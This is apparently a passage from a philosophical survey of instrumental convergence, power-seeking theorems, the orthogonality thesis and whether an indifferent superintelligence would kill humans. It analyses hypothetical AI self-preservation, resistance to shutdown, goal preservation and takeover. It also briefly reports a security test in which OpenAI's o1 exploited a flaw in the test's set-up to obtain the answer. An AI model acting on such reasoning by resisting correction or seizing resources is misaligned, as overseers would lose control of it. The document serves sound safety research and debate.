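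For less capable agents, researchers often assume that mistakes are random and that the agent chooses better options more often. This works badly for people, whose mistakes tend to be systematic. If a man means to save money but overspends every Friday, researchers who make this assumption will infer that he wants to overspend. Other researchers include a particular bias in their model, such as caring too much about the near future, and infer the person's preferences at the same time.

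We agree fairly well about what other people want. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that we share assumptions about human goals and failings. We have much less reason to apply those assumptions to a machine, which may not have human goals or failings. We might instead infer its goals from how it was trained, but training can produce a goal that nobody intended.

An observer can also look inside the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Only one possible pair of cards could beat her hand, but Bob is betting as if he has them. Alice calls. She may want to win his money and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to seduce him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confident manner that he will. These goals are exact opposites in this situation, but either would lead a rational player to call.

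If Alice were a program, we could tell from her code whether she was trying to win or lose. A version trying to win would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above a half. A version trying to lose would estimate that chance from Bob's behaviour and call if it was below a half. This works only if the variable labelled as her chance of winning represents that. A trained network has no such labels, so researchers have to work out what its parts represent before they can infer a goal from them.

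## Whether means can be predicted when ends are unknown

Some people say that nobody could understand a superintelligence's goals, but also predict that it would gather resources and stop anyone from switching it off. The prediction seems to contradict the first claim. The usual defence is that we can often predict what someone will need without knowing what they need it for. For example, a passport officer doesn't know why most people in the queue are travelling, but can expect nearly all of them to have a passport, whether they are going to a wedding or smuggling goods.

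Bostrom describes three ways to predict what a superintelligence would want. The first two are knowing which goal its designers built in and knowing whose brain they copied. Both require a goal that people can describe or already have, so neither helps with a goal beyond our concepts. The third is to work out what almost any agent would need. Bostrom thinks this becomes more useful as agents become more intelligent, because a more intelligent agent is more likely to notice what it needs.

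### Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's list

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced systems would have certain tendencies unless somebody explicitly counteracted them. *Institutional AI* (2026) lists five: improving themselves, keeping their goals intact, protecting themselves, acquiring resources, and behaving as rational economic agents. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) explains that Omohundro started from microeconomic theory rather than speculation about machine psychology. A system with almost any objective can make no further progress towards it once destroyed, so it has a reason to protect itself even if nobody programmed it to value its own existence.

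Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests that a machine has urges like human hunger. His own list also has five items, and he gives exceptions as well as reasons.

The first is self-preservation. An agent with a goal for the future can usually do more to achieve it if it continues to exist. But software can copy itself exactly, so a program might let someone delete one copy if others kept running.

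Bostrom thinks that keeping its final goal matters more to such a program than keeping any particular machine running. If its goal now is to make paperclips, it has a reason to make sure that this is still its goal next year. It might still change its goal on purpose, for example if other agents refused to deal with it unless they could see that it valued keeping its promises as an end in itself.

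Cognitive enhancement is on the list because better reasoning leads to better decisions. But thinking uses resources. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, then attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain. An agent with reliable advisers may also not need to know much itself.

Better technology lets an agent get more of what it wants from the same materials, but whether an invention counts as better depends on whose goals we consider. The handloom weavers who opposed mechanical looms, for example, may have been right about their own interests.

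Finally, Bostrom expects most agents to want resources, because advanced technology could turn matter and energy into almost anything. He thinks even an agent that wanted only 32 paperclips might, after making them, keep gathering resources to recheck the count, if this had no downside and the agent had nothing better to do. An agent has less reason to seek extra resources if it lacks the technology to use them or if its rivals already hold them.

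Later writers added "having many options" to the list. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes this as reaching and holding positions that keep more future goals achievable.

Put together, the argument runs:

1. A superintelligence has a goal and is good at choosing actions that achieve it.
2. For most goals, staying in operation and gaining resources would make success more likely.
3. An agent that is good at choosing actions will pursue whatever makes success more likely.
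4. Therefore, a superintelligence will probably try to stay in operation and gain resources, whatever its goal is.

One can use this argument without stating the goal, but its second premise is about "most goals" and is hard to check without some way of counting goals.

### Counting goals

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019, final version 2021), Turner, Smith and colleagues offered a way to count the goals for which seeking power is optimal. Some researchers had dismissed the idea of power-seeking machines as treating machines like people, and Turner and colleagues wanted to see whether the tendency would follow from the mathematics alone.

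In a simple example of their argument, a machine has a red button and a green button. The red button switches it off for good (outcome A). The green button keeps it running and lets it choose later between outcomes B, C and D. All we know about its goal is that the machine ranks the four outcomes from best to worst, without ties.

The four outcomes can be ranked in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways, and each outcome comes first in six of them. If all 24 rankings are equally likely, the machine's favourite is an outcome other than A 18 times in 24, so the green button is the better choice three times in four.

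The calculation doesn't depend on what the outcomes are. B might be a world full of paperclips or of untranslatable 92, the imaginary quantity that no human could grasp.

The general proof works by swapping rewards between outcomes. Suppose a machine gives A a reward of 9, B a reward of 5, C a reward of 2 and D a reward of 1, so it prefers to be off. If we swap A's reward with B's, C's or D's, we get a machine that prefers the green button. Each goal that favours the red button thus has three counterparts that favour the green one. Turner and colleagues prove a similar result for any environment in which the futures available after one action include a relabelled copy of those available after another, provided that the machine can't reach either set of futures in some other way.

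They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it in a situation *s* like this:

Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the total reward the machine could collect by following its best plan from *s*, and R(s) is the reward for being in *s*. The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much weight later rewards get. The average is over possible goals. If each outcome is worth a random amount between 0 and 1, being switched off scores 1/2, the average value of a single outcome. A machine that can settle in the better of two outcomes scores 2/3, and one that can settle in the best of three scores 3/4.

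The button example gives very different answers if we change what we assume about the outcomes:

| Assumption | Chance that staying on is best |
|---|---|
| All 24 rankings are equally likely | 3 in 4 |
| Training has made being off the favourite half the time | 1 in 2 |
| Staying on leads to a choice of 99 outcomes, and each of the 100 is equally likely to be the favourite | 99 in 100 |
| Switching off leads to a choice of nine outcomes, and each of the 12 is equally likely to be the favourite | 1 in 4 |

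The figure of three in four comes entirely from treating the four outcomes alike. The theorem only counts the ways of arranging rewards, and to turn that count into a probability, we have to assume that all arrangements are equally likely. Turner and colleagues also prove their results for machines that choose perfectly, and leave trained systems to later work.

The last row of the table adapts an example from the philosopher David Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He replaces the single switched-off state with Dreamland, a large network of states where the machine does harmless things such as counting sheep. It can move between these states but can never leave the network. Counting states in the same way implies that most machines would choose Dreamland. If they would, we could remove the danger by telling them about it. If they wouldn't, because an intelligent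 machine would see that the dreams are much alike, then counting states is a poor guide to whether it would resist being switched off.

Dreamland is an even bigger problem if the machine's goal is beyond our concepts, because we decide what counts as one outcome. The machine might care about differences we can't detect between switched-off futures, or it might see no difference between B, C and D. We could therefore count too few outcomes or too many.

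### What the critics dispute

Gallow argues in *Instrumental Divergence* that an agent will not necessarily pursue something that would help it. Being a billionaire might help him with his projects, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because it would take too much time and he might fail. To predict what an agent will do, we need to know what it would have to give up, and that depends on what it wants.

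He imagines a superintelligence called Sia, who might want something "too cognitively alien to be described in English". For the sake of argument, he grants that she has desires and that we should treat them as a random draw. He makes three assumptions about this draw. First, we don't expect any possible world to satisfy her better than any other. Second, each world is as likely to be better than average by any given amount as to be worse by that amount. Third, learning how much she likes one world gives us no information about how much she likes another.

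If Sia faces a single choice between two actions, she is then equally likely to prefer either, whatever they are. With three or more actions, she is somewhat more likely to choose those that leave less to chance. The value she places on an action with a nearly certain result depends almost entirely on that result, which she may love or hate, while the value of an action with many possible results is an average over them and so tends to be less extreme. In one of Gallow's illustrations, the chances of her choosing each of three actions are about 38%, 33% and 29%. He also finds that she is biased towards keeping her present desires and towards actions that give her more choices later. He finds no bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, new technology or resources.

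His result about pairs of actions is compatible with the button example. The machine has three complete plans that begin with the green button and one that begins with the red. Each green plan is as likely to be worse than the red plan as better, but the best of the four plans is green three times in four, because three of the four are green. Gallow accepts this bias towards later choices but denies that it amounts to a bias towards power in any ordinary sense.

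The assumption that Sia's feelings about different worlds are unrelated is hard to accept. If she loves a world with a thousand paperclips, we would expect her to like a world with a thousand and one. Most goals that people can describe make similar worlds similarly attractive, and if a goal is to have more of something, resources will often help. Gallow told critics of a draft that his probabilities were the right place to object, but asked which they would use instead. It is hard to see how anyone could answer that question for a goal that no human can describe.

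In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a colleague challenge one item on Bostrom's list, the claim that a rational agent will tend to preserve its goals because doing so helps it achieve them. They argue that instrumental rationality requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has, so once an agent has dropped a goal, it doesn't violate this requirement by not pursuing it.

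Bostrom's defenders can reply that the agent makes its decision before the change. A machine that wants paperclips today can foresee that it will make fewer of them if it wants staples tomorrow, so it has a reason to prevent the change. Gallow's model supports this reply, since Sia is biased towards keeping her desires. These two criticisms of Bostrom therefore conflict over goal preservation.

Thorstad mainly argues against a stronger conclusion than the one in the numbered argument. He distinguishes three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He thinks the usual arguments fail to establish the third. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

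This objection also matters for the weaker conclusion. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that staying in operation might serve one of an agent's goals without serving the whole set, so we need to know all the goals and their weights. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that the usual scenarios involve an agent whose single overriding goal determines everything else, whereas a mixture of values requires compromises. A machine with many goals could still rank outcomes consistently, and the button example would then apply to its overall ranking, but we couldn't work out that ranking from any one goal.

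Thorstad also questions what we can infer about a real agent from the swaps in the theorem. He can help an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, or rob her, which he values at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. If we add blackmail and murder to his options, most ways of assigning his values to the options favour a crime, yet he is no more likely to commit one. Thorstad expects something similar of a superintelligence that has learned its values from reasonably good, though imperfect, training.

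This is a good reason not to treat a system as a random draw when we know something about how its training shaped it. People who think we know nothing about its goals can't use this reply, because it requires knowing that training made some goals more likely than others. But they can't rely much on equal odds either, because those odds would reflect only their ignorance, as when someone who knows nothing about ten racehorses gives each one chance in ten.

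### Which option gives more power

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) defends part of the idea. He too treats the machine's goals as random, but he doesn't assume that the value it places on one outcome is unrelated to the value it places on another. He assumes that we have no reason in advance to think it favours one outcome over another, that we can't rule out any goal, and that it isn't indifferent to everything. He also assumes that it chooses the option with the best average result by its own standards.

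If one option then offers everything another does and more, the machine is more likely than not to choose it. If the option extends what the machine can do in every direction, the machine will almost certainly choose it and accept at least a small risk to get it. Survival usually fits this description, because a surviving machine can either do nothing, as a destroyed one would, or do something else. Free information fits too, because an agent can always ignore what it learns. Tarsney thinks all-purpose resources such as money and computing power fit less well.

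In most real choices, each option closes off something that the other leaves open. Suppose that there are four possible outcomes. A shield would let the machine rule out one of them and leave the other three equally likely. A lever would let it raise the chance of one outcome to a half and leave the others at one in six each. The machine can have the shield or the lever, but not both. These are its chances of a good outcome:

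| Machine | With the shield | With the lever |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (three outcomes are good, one is bad) | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please (one outcome is good, three are bad) | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An easily pleased machine will take the shield, and one that is hard to please will take the lever. Unless we know which kind it is, we can't rank the two options by power in a way that predicts its choice. Tarsney generalizes this example to prove that no ranking of all possible options by power can reliably predict the choices of an agent with unknown goals. He thus rejects the often unstated assumption that we can always tell which option gives an agent more power.

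Tarsney makes an exception for near-absolute power. A machine that could bring about almost any outcome with near certainty would hardly need to choose between different means, such as shields and levers. Most agents would want such power, unless their prospects were already excellent or gaining it meant giving up a great deal. If a superintelligence exists alongside many rivals of similar strength, he thinks convergence may be of relatively little use in predicting what it will do.

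### Predicting the winner of a chess game

In his 2026 debate with Lumpenspace, Shapira defended prediction by comparing it to chess. He doesn't know what move a superhuman player will make, but he can predict that it will win. Chess ratings make it possible to calculate such predictions without looking at any moves. By the usual formula, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91% on average.

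Lumpenspace replied that a mouse could reason the same way. It might not know what a man will do next, but it could model him as an agent "that is gonna win at taking cheese".

The comparison with chess is weak, as the reply shows, because we know the aim of chess from its rules. The mouse has only guessed that the man wants cheese, as it does. Some of its predictions would still come true, since people can take cheese from mice whenever they like. But when the man baits a mousetrap with cheddar and walks away, the mouse's theory implies that he has made a mistake by leaving the cheese behind.

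People could make the mouse's error while watching a board game. In losing chess, players must capture whenever they can, and the first to lose all their pieces wins. Someone who watched a strong program play this game and thought it was ordinary chess would confidently predict the wrong winner.

Shapira could still appeal to instrumental convergence. Whichever game the program is playing, it will do better with more time to think, and it can't win if someone unplugs it. Those predictions hold even if the observer is wrong about its aim. But beginners at ordinary chess also learn to treat their pieces as resources, and in losing chess the pieces are a burden. An observer who doesn't know which game the program is playing can't tell which things on the board would help it win.

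Yudkowsky and Soares use a more cautious method in *Taking the AI's Perspective*. They pick an objective and ask how an agent that cared about nothing else could get more of it. This can rule out some actions, but it can't show what a superintelligence would do, because the superintelligence might think of something better. They apply the method to AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber's proposal to build an AI whose only goal was to find simple explanations for what it observed. Schmidhuber expected the AI to value people as a source of science and art. But it could find many more simple explanations by building devices that turn a short starting number into complicated output, and then revealing the number, than by keeping people around to make art.

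The method works well for strange goals, but it can't be applied to a goal beyond our concepts, because nobody could state the goal in order to ask how to get more of it.

### Whether we could trust our idea of a resource

If yeast could form theories, it might claim that people need sugar for whatever they are trying to do, because yeast lives on sugar. This theory would fit a brewer, who buys a lot of sugar-rich malt, but not a dentist, whose work doesn't require sugar. The yeast would also count alcohol as waste because it poisons the cell, although alcohol is a large part of what the brewer is paying for.

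The yeast's theory generalises from what yeast needs. Our prediction that a superintelligence would seek energy, matter and computing power may also reflect our own needs, but it rests partly on physics. Any machine that lifts a weight or erases its memory has to use energy, whatever it is trying to achieve. The passport officer's prediction is reliable for a similar reason. It depends on how borders work and hardly at all on what travellers want.

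Our more specific lists of resources are less reliable. Silver miners in Bohemia once threw away pitchblende, a mineral that later became a valuable source of uranium. Bostrom allows that a superintelligence might use undiscovered physics. It might then ignore our power stations and want something we throw away. We could guard against this by defining a resource as whatever helps the system achieve its goal, but then the prediction that it will seek resources would be uninformative. Gallow makes the same complaint about defining power this way. He says that birthday candles are also worth having in that sense if they cost nothing, but nobody expects superintelligent robots to carry them.

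Anyone who uses the yeast analogy to show that we couldn't understand a superintelligence's goals therefore has to limit the analogy. If we were as ignorant as yeast, we would know nothing about the machine's means or ends, and would have no grounds for predicting that it would want electricity. To predict that, we have to know a good deal about the world it acts in, even if we know very little about its goals. This makes us more like apes, which in experiments can often tell what a person is trying to get without knowing why.

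### The least we have to assume

We need to assume very little about a goal to predict that a machine will resist being switched off. Let V(on) be how well the machine expects things to go, by its own standard, if it keeps running, and V(off) how well it expects them to go if someone switches it off. Let C be the cost of resisting, measured by the same standard. If the machine chooses whatever it expects to go best, it will resist when

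V(on) − V(off) > C

We can predict that a machine would resist being shut down without knowing the standard by which it judges futures, even if no human could grasp that standard. We have to assume only that the machine consistently prefers some futures to others, and that it expects staying in operation to bring about enough of what it prefers to be worth the trouble of resisting. If both assumptions hold, we don't need to count possible goals or treat the machine's goals as a random draw.

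The assumption can be false. A machine that cares only about the next five seconds has little reason to resist a shutdown planned for tomorrow. Another might want to be switched off, or expect a copy to finish its work. A machine might also follow a rule against obstructing its operators, even when breaking the rule would bring about more of what it wants. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what promoting a goal means, and the inequality works only for goals that a machine promotes by making things go better. Tarsney mostly leaves such rules for later work, but he suggests that if we know nothing about an agent, we should think it as likely to be attracted to seeking power as averse to it.

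We might have evidence for the assumption without knowing the goal. A company that trains a system to finish jobs lasting several weeks has some reason to think the system will care about what happens next week, even if the company can't say what the system's goal is.

Other predictions require further assumptions. We can predict that a machine will seek electricity only if we assume that having more would help it achieve its goal more than the effort of getting it would hinder it. This assumption is false in Gallow's example of a machine that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, because any time spent gathering resources would delay the milk. Predicting that a machine will protect its goal requires assuming that it judges a future change of goal by the goal it has now. If *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* is right, a machine could be perfectly rational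 and still let its goal change.

Someone can think that no human could state a superintelligence's goal and still predict that it would resist being switched off. But this prediction assumes that the machine could achieve more of what it wants by staying on, which is a claim about its goal, so someone who thinks we could know nothing at all about the goal can't consistently make it.

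## Whether indifference would harm us

A machine could gather resources and resist shutdown without hurting anybody. People who expect it to kill us usually add that it wouldn't care about us, and that this indifference would be enough to lead it to kill us. Yudkowsky (2008) wrote, in a sentence often quoted since, that an AI neither hates you nor loves you, "but you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". Soares defends the idea at greater length in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023).

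The full argument has more premises than that sentence suggests:

1. The system gives human interests no weight, either for or against.
2. It can always achieve a little more of its goal with more matter and energy.
3. Taking that matter and energy would destroy things people need to live.
4. Sparing those things would cost the system something, and people could offer nothing worth as much in return.
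5. People could not stop it.
6. Therefore, the system would destroy what we need, and we would die as a side effect.

This argument works even if nobody knows what the superintelligence's goal is. But Soares limits his post to a system that is completely indifferent to us, and he accepts that the indifference needs a separate argument. Someone who thinks a superintelligence would care about us slightly can agree with nearly everything in it.

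### What a machine could want from the Earth

Soares argues that a superintelligence that gives us no weight will use the Earth if it gains more by doing so than it uses up. The Earth is a tiny part of the solar system, so the superintelligence might mine asteroids instead, but he replies that it could do both. He mentions the energy stored in living things, and recalls from an old calculation that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area.

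That is roughly right for land. *Estimates for the Prebiotic Reaction Volume Necessary for the Origin of Life* (2026) uses an estimate of 450 billion tonnes of carbon in plants, which comes to about six kilograms of dry plant matter per square metre of land. Burning all of it would release about as much energy as the land receives from sunlight in a week. But the Sun as a whole emits that much energy in about 40 millionths of a second, so a system with access to the Sun would gain almost nothing by burning forests.

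A better reason to worry is that a machine could kill us by surrounding the Sun with collectors that caught all its light (a Dyson sphere), which would freeze the Earth. *On eating the sun* (2025) explains that the Sun would be useful because it contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years of us, and a computer's maximum theoretical speed depends on the energy locked in its mass. In a reply to Soares, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano finds it more plausible that the by-products of very rapid industrial growth would ruin the climate.

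Soares also argues that a superintelligence might kill people to stop them from building another one, which might threaten it. Killing them may be easier than watching them. Another commenter answered that providing several superintelligent guards for every living person would take few resources compared with feeding that person.

### What people have done to other species

Humans are the only species we know of that has reshaped a planet to suit itself, so our treatment of other species is the closest thing we have to a test of the argument. In 2018 Yinon Bar-On and colleagues estimated how much carbon each major group of living things contains. In 2022 Patrick Schultheiss and colleagues estimated how much carbon ants contain and how many ants there are, which they put at about 20 quadrillion, or two and a half million for every person.

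| Group | Carbon (millions of tonnes) |
|---|---|
| Bacteria | 70,000 |
| Livestock | 100 |
| People | 60 |
| Ants | 12 |
| Wild mammals | 7 |

Bar-On and colleagues calculated that wild mammals once contained about six times as much carbon as they do now. Over the same period, the carbon in all mammals, including people and livestock, rose about fourfold. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* argues that the figure for past wild mammals is far less certain than most people who repeat it realise. If past herds were larger than scientists have assumed, wild mammals have declined even further.

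Estimates of how much wild mammals weigh today are also disputed. In *Reply to Santini et al*, Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) reject a rival method that puts the live weight of 158 wild mammal species at 55 million tonnes, because about 85% of that comes from ten species. Even by the rival method, humans would outweigh those animals, since we weigh about 390 million tonnes.

Human indifference harms some species more than others. Most bacteria live deep underground, out of reach of construction. Ants need little space, breed quickly and find plenty to eat in gardens and kitchens. Argentine ants, for example, do very well in San Francisco. Large mammals need a lot of land, breed slowly, and often live where people want to farm. Indifference destroyed the Xerces blue, a butterfly that lived on San Francisco's sand dunes. Nobody wanted it gone, but the city spread over the dunes,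 and the butterfly was last seen in the early 1940s.

Gorillas are a less straightforward case because people are not indifferent to them. Only a few hundred mountain gorillas were left in the 1980s, but rangers and vets now look after them, and there are more than 1,000. There were about 360,000 western lowland gorillas by a 2018 estimate, but hunting and disease were reducing their numbers by nearly 3% a year. Because hunters want meat and rangers want the gorillas to survive, we can't learn much from either group about how a machine that wants nothing from us would treat us.

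Horses are a better guide to what happens when a species stops being useful. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 but only about 3 million by 1960, after cars and tractors had taken over their work, even though nobody had anything against them. Soares points out that the remaining horses exist largely because some people enjoy having them.

Builders sometimes pay attention to soil bacteria. A builder who wants living soil for the gardens may strip off the topsoil before he starts and store it in low heaps, because microbes that need air die in the middle of a tall one. On old industrial sites, contractors feed bacteria that break down spilled oil. Engineers also look out for bacteria that corrode buried steel. In each case, people pay attention to the bacteria for the sake of their own projects. They may treat bacteria well for years without giving the bacteria's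 interests any weight, and stop as soon as they find a cheaper method.

Whether this record is reassuring depends on which species we resemble. We are numerous and adaptable, like ants. But we breed slowly, need enormous areas of farmland and can't live long outside a narrow range of temperatures, which makes us more like the large mammals. Ants also benefit from sharing our need for breathable air, a mild climate and growing plants, because we partly look after them by looking after ourselves. A superintelligence might not share these needs, since machines don't need oxygen, which rusts their parts. If Stock is right that computers do best in a cold vacuum, a superintelligence might leave the Earth's surface alone. We would then be more like the bacteria deep underground, except that we would still need sunlight.

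### The price of sunlight

By the time the Sun's light reaches us, it has spread over a sphere whose radius is our distance from the Sun, *d*. The Earth, with radius *R*, blocks a disc of that light. The share it intercepts is therefore

πR² / 4πd² = (6.4 × 10⁶)² / (4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or about 4.5 parts in ten billion. Someone who earned $50,000 a year and gave away the same share of it would part with one cent every 440 years.

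This is the least the system would have to give up to leave the Earth its full sunlight. The Sun is a wide disc rather than a point, so a gap in the collectors large enough to show us the whole disc would also let out light that misses the Earth, unless the system caught that light further away. But a system that wanted only to keep us alive could use much less power. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would be enough for everyone, about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

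That last calculation comes from Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences...* (2024), which argues that a superintelligence wouldn't spare us just because doing so would take so little. Yudkowsky compares the machine to Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire. The same share of Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77. He could easily afford to send you that much, but he won't without a reason. Giving money away at random wouldn't help either, because he would run out after about two billion gifts, and far more gifts are possible.

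Yudkowsky is right about a machine that doesn't care about us at all. Sparing us would mean giving up something, however small, and such a machine would get nothing in return.

We might try to pay for the sunlight. Economists have known since David Ricardo that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky illustrates this with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns:

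| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Hours to make 10 hot dogs | 6 | 10 |
| Hours to make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| Total hours without trade | 26 | 50 |
| Total hours with trade | 25 | 45 |

With trade, Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs, and Freedonia swaps 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs. Both save time, even though Freedonia makes buns and hot dogs faster than Sylvania does.

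But Ricardo compared trading with not trading, not with taking over Sylvania. If the Freedonians didn't care what happened to the Sylvanians, and could do more with Sylvania's land than the Sylvanians could offer them for leaving it alone, they would do better to take it. A farmer with a tractor was in this position, because the land that fed his horses could grow something else. We could trade for our sunlight only if we used it to make something the machine valued more than what it could make with the same light, and Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if we could.

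He also has to explain why a machine would want all the sunlight and not just a few gigawatts. His short answer is that if a company's AI escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. Companies want systems that keep trying when a problem is hard. He cites a security test of OpenAI's model o1, in which the program it was supposed to break into failed to start. The model found a flaw in the test's set-up and used it to start a new copy of the program with an instruction to reveal the answer. This is good evidence of persistence at a task, but a persistent system need not have a limitless goal. For example, a chess program can defend every pawn and still have a goal that ends with the game.

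His longer answer is that training would probably produce a messy goal with many parts, at least one of which would always benefit from a little more energy. If there were a hundred parts, and each independently had a 5% chance of being one that always benefits, the chance of there being at least one would be over 99%.

### Caring a little

One can also use the same arithmetic against Yudkowsky. If a goal has a hundred parts, one of them might involve some concern for the people who built the system. Christiano doesn't use numbers like these, but he thinks minds tend to end up with messy preferences and that there are many ways for a mind to care slightly about the civilisation that created it.

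Even slight concern for us could be enough for a superintelligence to spare us, because it would give up so little by doing so. Christiano guesses that killing us would increase its resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. Keeping the Earth habitable might delay its expansion by about a month. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on preserving nature, honouring gods they doubt exist, and treating fictional characters well. He knows of no intelligent system that we could be confident would not care at all.

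He thinks that if AI systems took over, the chance of billions of deaths would be closer to 50% than to 99%, and he gives three causes that he considers more likely than indifference. Systems at war with each other might need every advantage, and a delay of a few days could decide who won, though it would hardly matter to a system with no rivals. A fairly weak system might kill people, or threaten to, because it couldn't take control any other way. And a system might want something specific that we got in the way of, such as turning the Earth into a data centre.

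Christiano's estimate that a machine would give up little by sparing people applies mainly to one that has already taken control. During a war or a takeover, sparing them could mean giving up a lot, and a machine that cared about them only slightly might not do it.

Soares accepts that a superintelligence might well care a little about something like humans, but he doubts that this would save us, because the machine might prefer its own improved version of us. He suspects that people who set out to preserve nature would also want to change it, perhaps to stop wild animals suffering. People's fondness for dogs similarly led them to breed the descendants of wolves into pugs, which have trouble breathing. Christiano would not be surprised by a harmful preference either, since he says that a tiny preference one way or the other decides the outcome when so few resources are at stake.

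They therefore disagree about whether a machine would care about us at all and, if it did, what its concern would be for. Neither of them can calculate that. Another commenter on the post estimated a 50% chance that a hostile takeover would kill more than 99% of people and later lowered it to about 20%, which suggests that such estimates are not firm.

### Cooperation, avoidance and neglect

Some people think the argument exaggerates how often the strong destroy the weak. Rivals in nature often coexist. They may help each other, as Ethiopian wolves and gelada monkeys seem to. The wolves catch more rodents among the grazing monkeys than they do alone, and they rarely attack the young monkeys. Rivals may also avoid each other, as swimmers and jellyfish do, or ignore each other, as people and most plankton do. A more capable machine would find easier ways to kill us, but also easier ways to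 work with us or avoid us, so we can't predict its choice from its capability alone.

The last point is sound, but the examples are weak evidence about what the machine would choose. A count of today's arrangements leaves out the species that did not survive theirs. Most of the pairs counted also want different things, while the indifference argument is about pairs that want the same thing. Cooperation also lasts only while each side needs the other. If the wolves could catch rodents without the monkeys, the young monkeys would be in more danger. A superintelligence might need people at first, to run power stations and build robots, but it would probably need them less every year.

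### Whether intelligence brings moral insight

A superintelligence might also care about us because it had worked out that it should. This is an objection to the orthogonality thesis, which allows almost any intelligence to have almost any goal. The economist Bryan Caplan (2016), replying to a list of Yudkowsky's claims, quoted a version of the thesis that includes the statement "moral internalism is false". Moral internalism is the view that anyone who really recognises an act as wrong will be moved not to do it. Caplan agreed that AIs are not automatically nice and assumed that the rest of the quoted thesis meant much the same, but denying internalism is a different claim. As Bostrom's defence of the thesis allows, a machine could be cruel even if internalism were true, because it might never have recognised anything as wrong.

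The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued in 2021 that the usual case for danger relies on two meanings of "intelligence". In their view, when people say that a superintelligence would escape our control, they mean that it would surpass us at everything, including ethical reasoning, but when they say that it could have any goal, they mean only that it would be good at finding means to an end. Müller and Cannon think a machine with the wider kind of intelligence would reflect on its goal and see that paperclips are not worth killing for. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) sets out their argument and replies to it.

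Häggström agrees that a paperclip maximiser could reflect on its goal. But it would judge any new goal by how many paperclips would result, so, like Bostrom, he expects it to keep its current goal in nearly every case. An exception would be if a stronger machine promised to maintain a mountain of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the maximiser changed its goal, and to destroy every paperclip it found if the maximiser didn't. The maximiser would then change its goal, because doing so would result in more paperclips.

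Müller and Cannon also imagine a superintelligence whose goal is to win at the board game Go. They ask why it could realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, but not that killing all humans has negative utility. Häggström replies that it can consider both ideas and will reject the second as false, just as it would reject the claim that the moon is made of green cheese. For this machine, "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go. If we instead define the phrase as breaking the Ten Commandments, the machine will agree that killing us has negative utility, but it will still try to win.

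This reply works only if no moral truth would change the machine's mind, and Häggström admits that his reasoning is partly circular. When a biologist asked him why a paperclip maximiser couldn't discover a worthier goal and adopt it, he answered that in that case its goal had never really been paperclips. That answer assumes that a superintelligence can have a fixed final goal.

He thinks morality would restrain the machine only if three things were true: there are objective moral truths, a sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and knowing them would make it act on them. Philosophers dispute all three, and experience with people gives little support to the third. In a study by Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust, ethics professors were more likely than professors outside philosophy to say that eating meat is wrong, but not clearly less likely to have eaten it at their last evening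 meal. An internalist, who holds that moral judgments always carry some motivation, can reply that the professors felt some reluctance and overcame it, but a machine could overcome its reluctance too.

*Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen 2016) argues that a superintelligence could arrive at ethics even if there are no objective moral truths. The argument begins with the difficulty of writing down a goal. Even "maximise paperclips" doesn't settle whether staples count, or clips too small to hold paper, or clips that nobody can use because the machine has turned all the people and paper into clips. Nobody could answer every such question in advance, so the machine would have to learn what its goal is. Petersen thinks it would look for the interpretation that best fits all its other beliefs and goals.

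The machine's plans must also fit together over time. Parfit imagined a man whose plans don't, because he doesn't care what happens to him on future Tuesdays. He books a painful operation for Tuesday to save money on anaesthetic, knowing that when Tuesday comes he will be horrified and cancel it. To go through with the operation, he would have to hire thugs to drag him to the hospital. To avoid such conflicts, an agent has to take its future self's goals into account. But software can copy and rewrite itself, so no sharp line separates its future self from its descendants, or its past self from its designers. Petersen argues that the machine would therefore try to make its goal fit those of its descendants and designers, and then everyone else's, since its designers are not sharply separate from other people either. Reasoning that gives weight to everyone's goals is close to what many philosophers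 mean by ethics.

The step from successors to designers is the hardest to accept. A machine has a reason to make its successors share its goal, because they will act on it after the machine has gone. It has no similar reason to share its designers' goals. A woman may know exactly why her parents wanted her to be a doctor and still coherently choose to be a potter. Petersen grants that someone could coherently want to maximise suffering, so his argument needs the claims about successors and predecessors. It doesn't apply to a goal simple enough to specify exactly, such as making as many copies as possible of one precisely described piece of wire.

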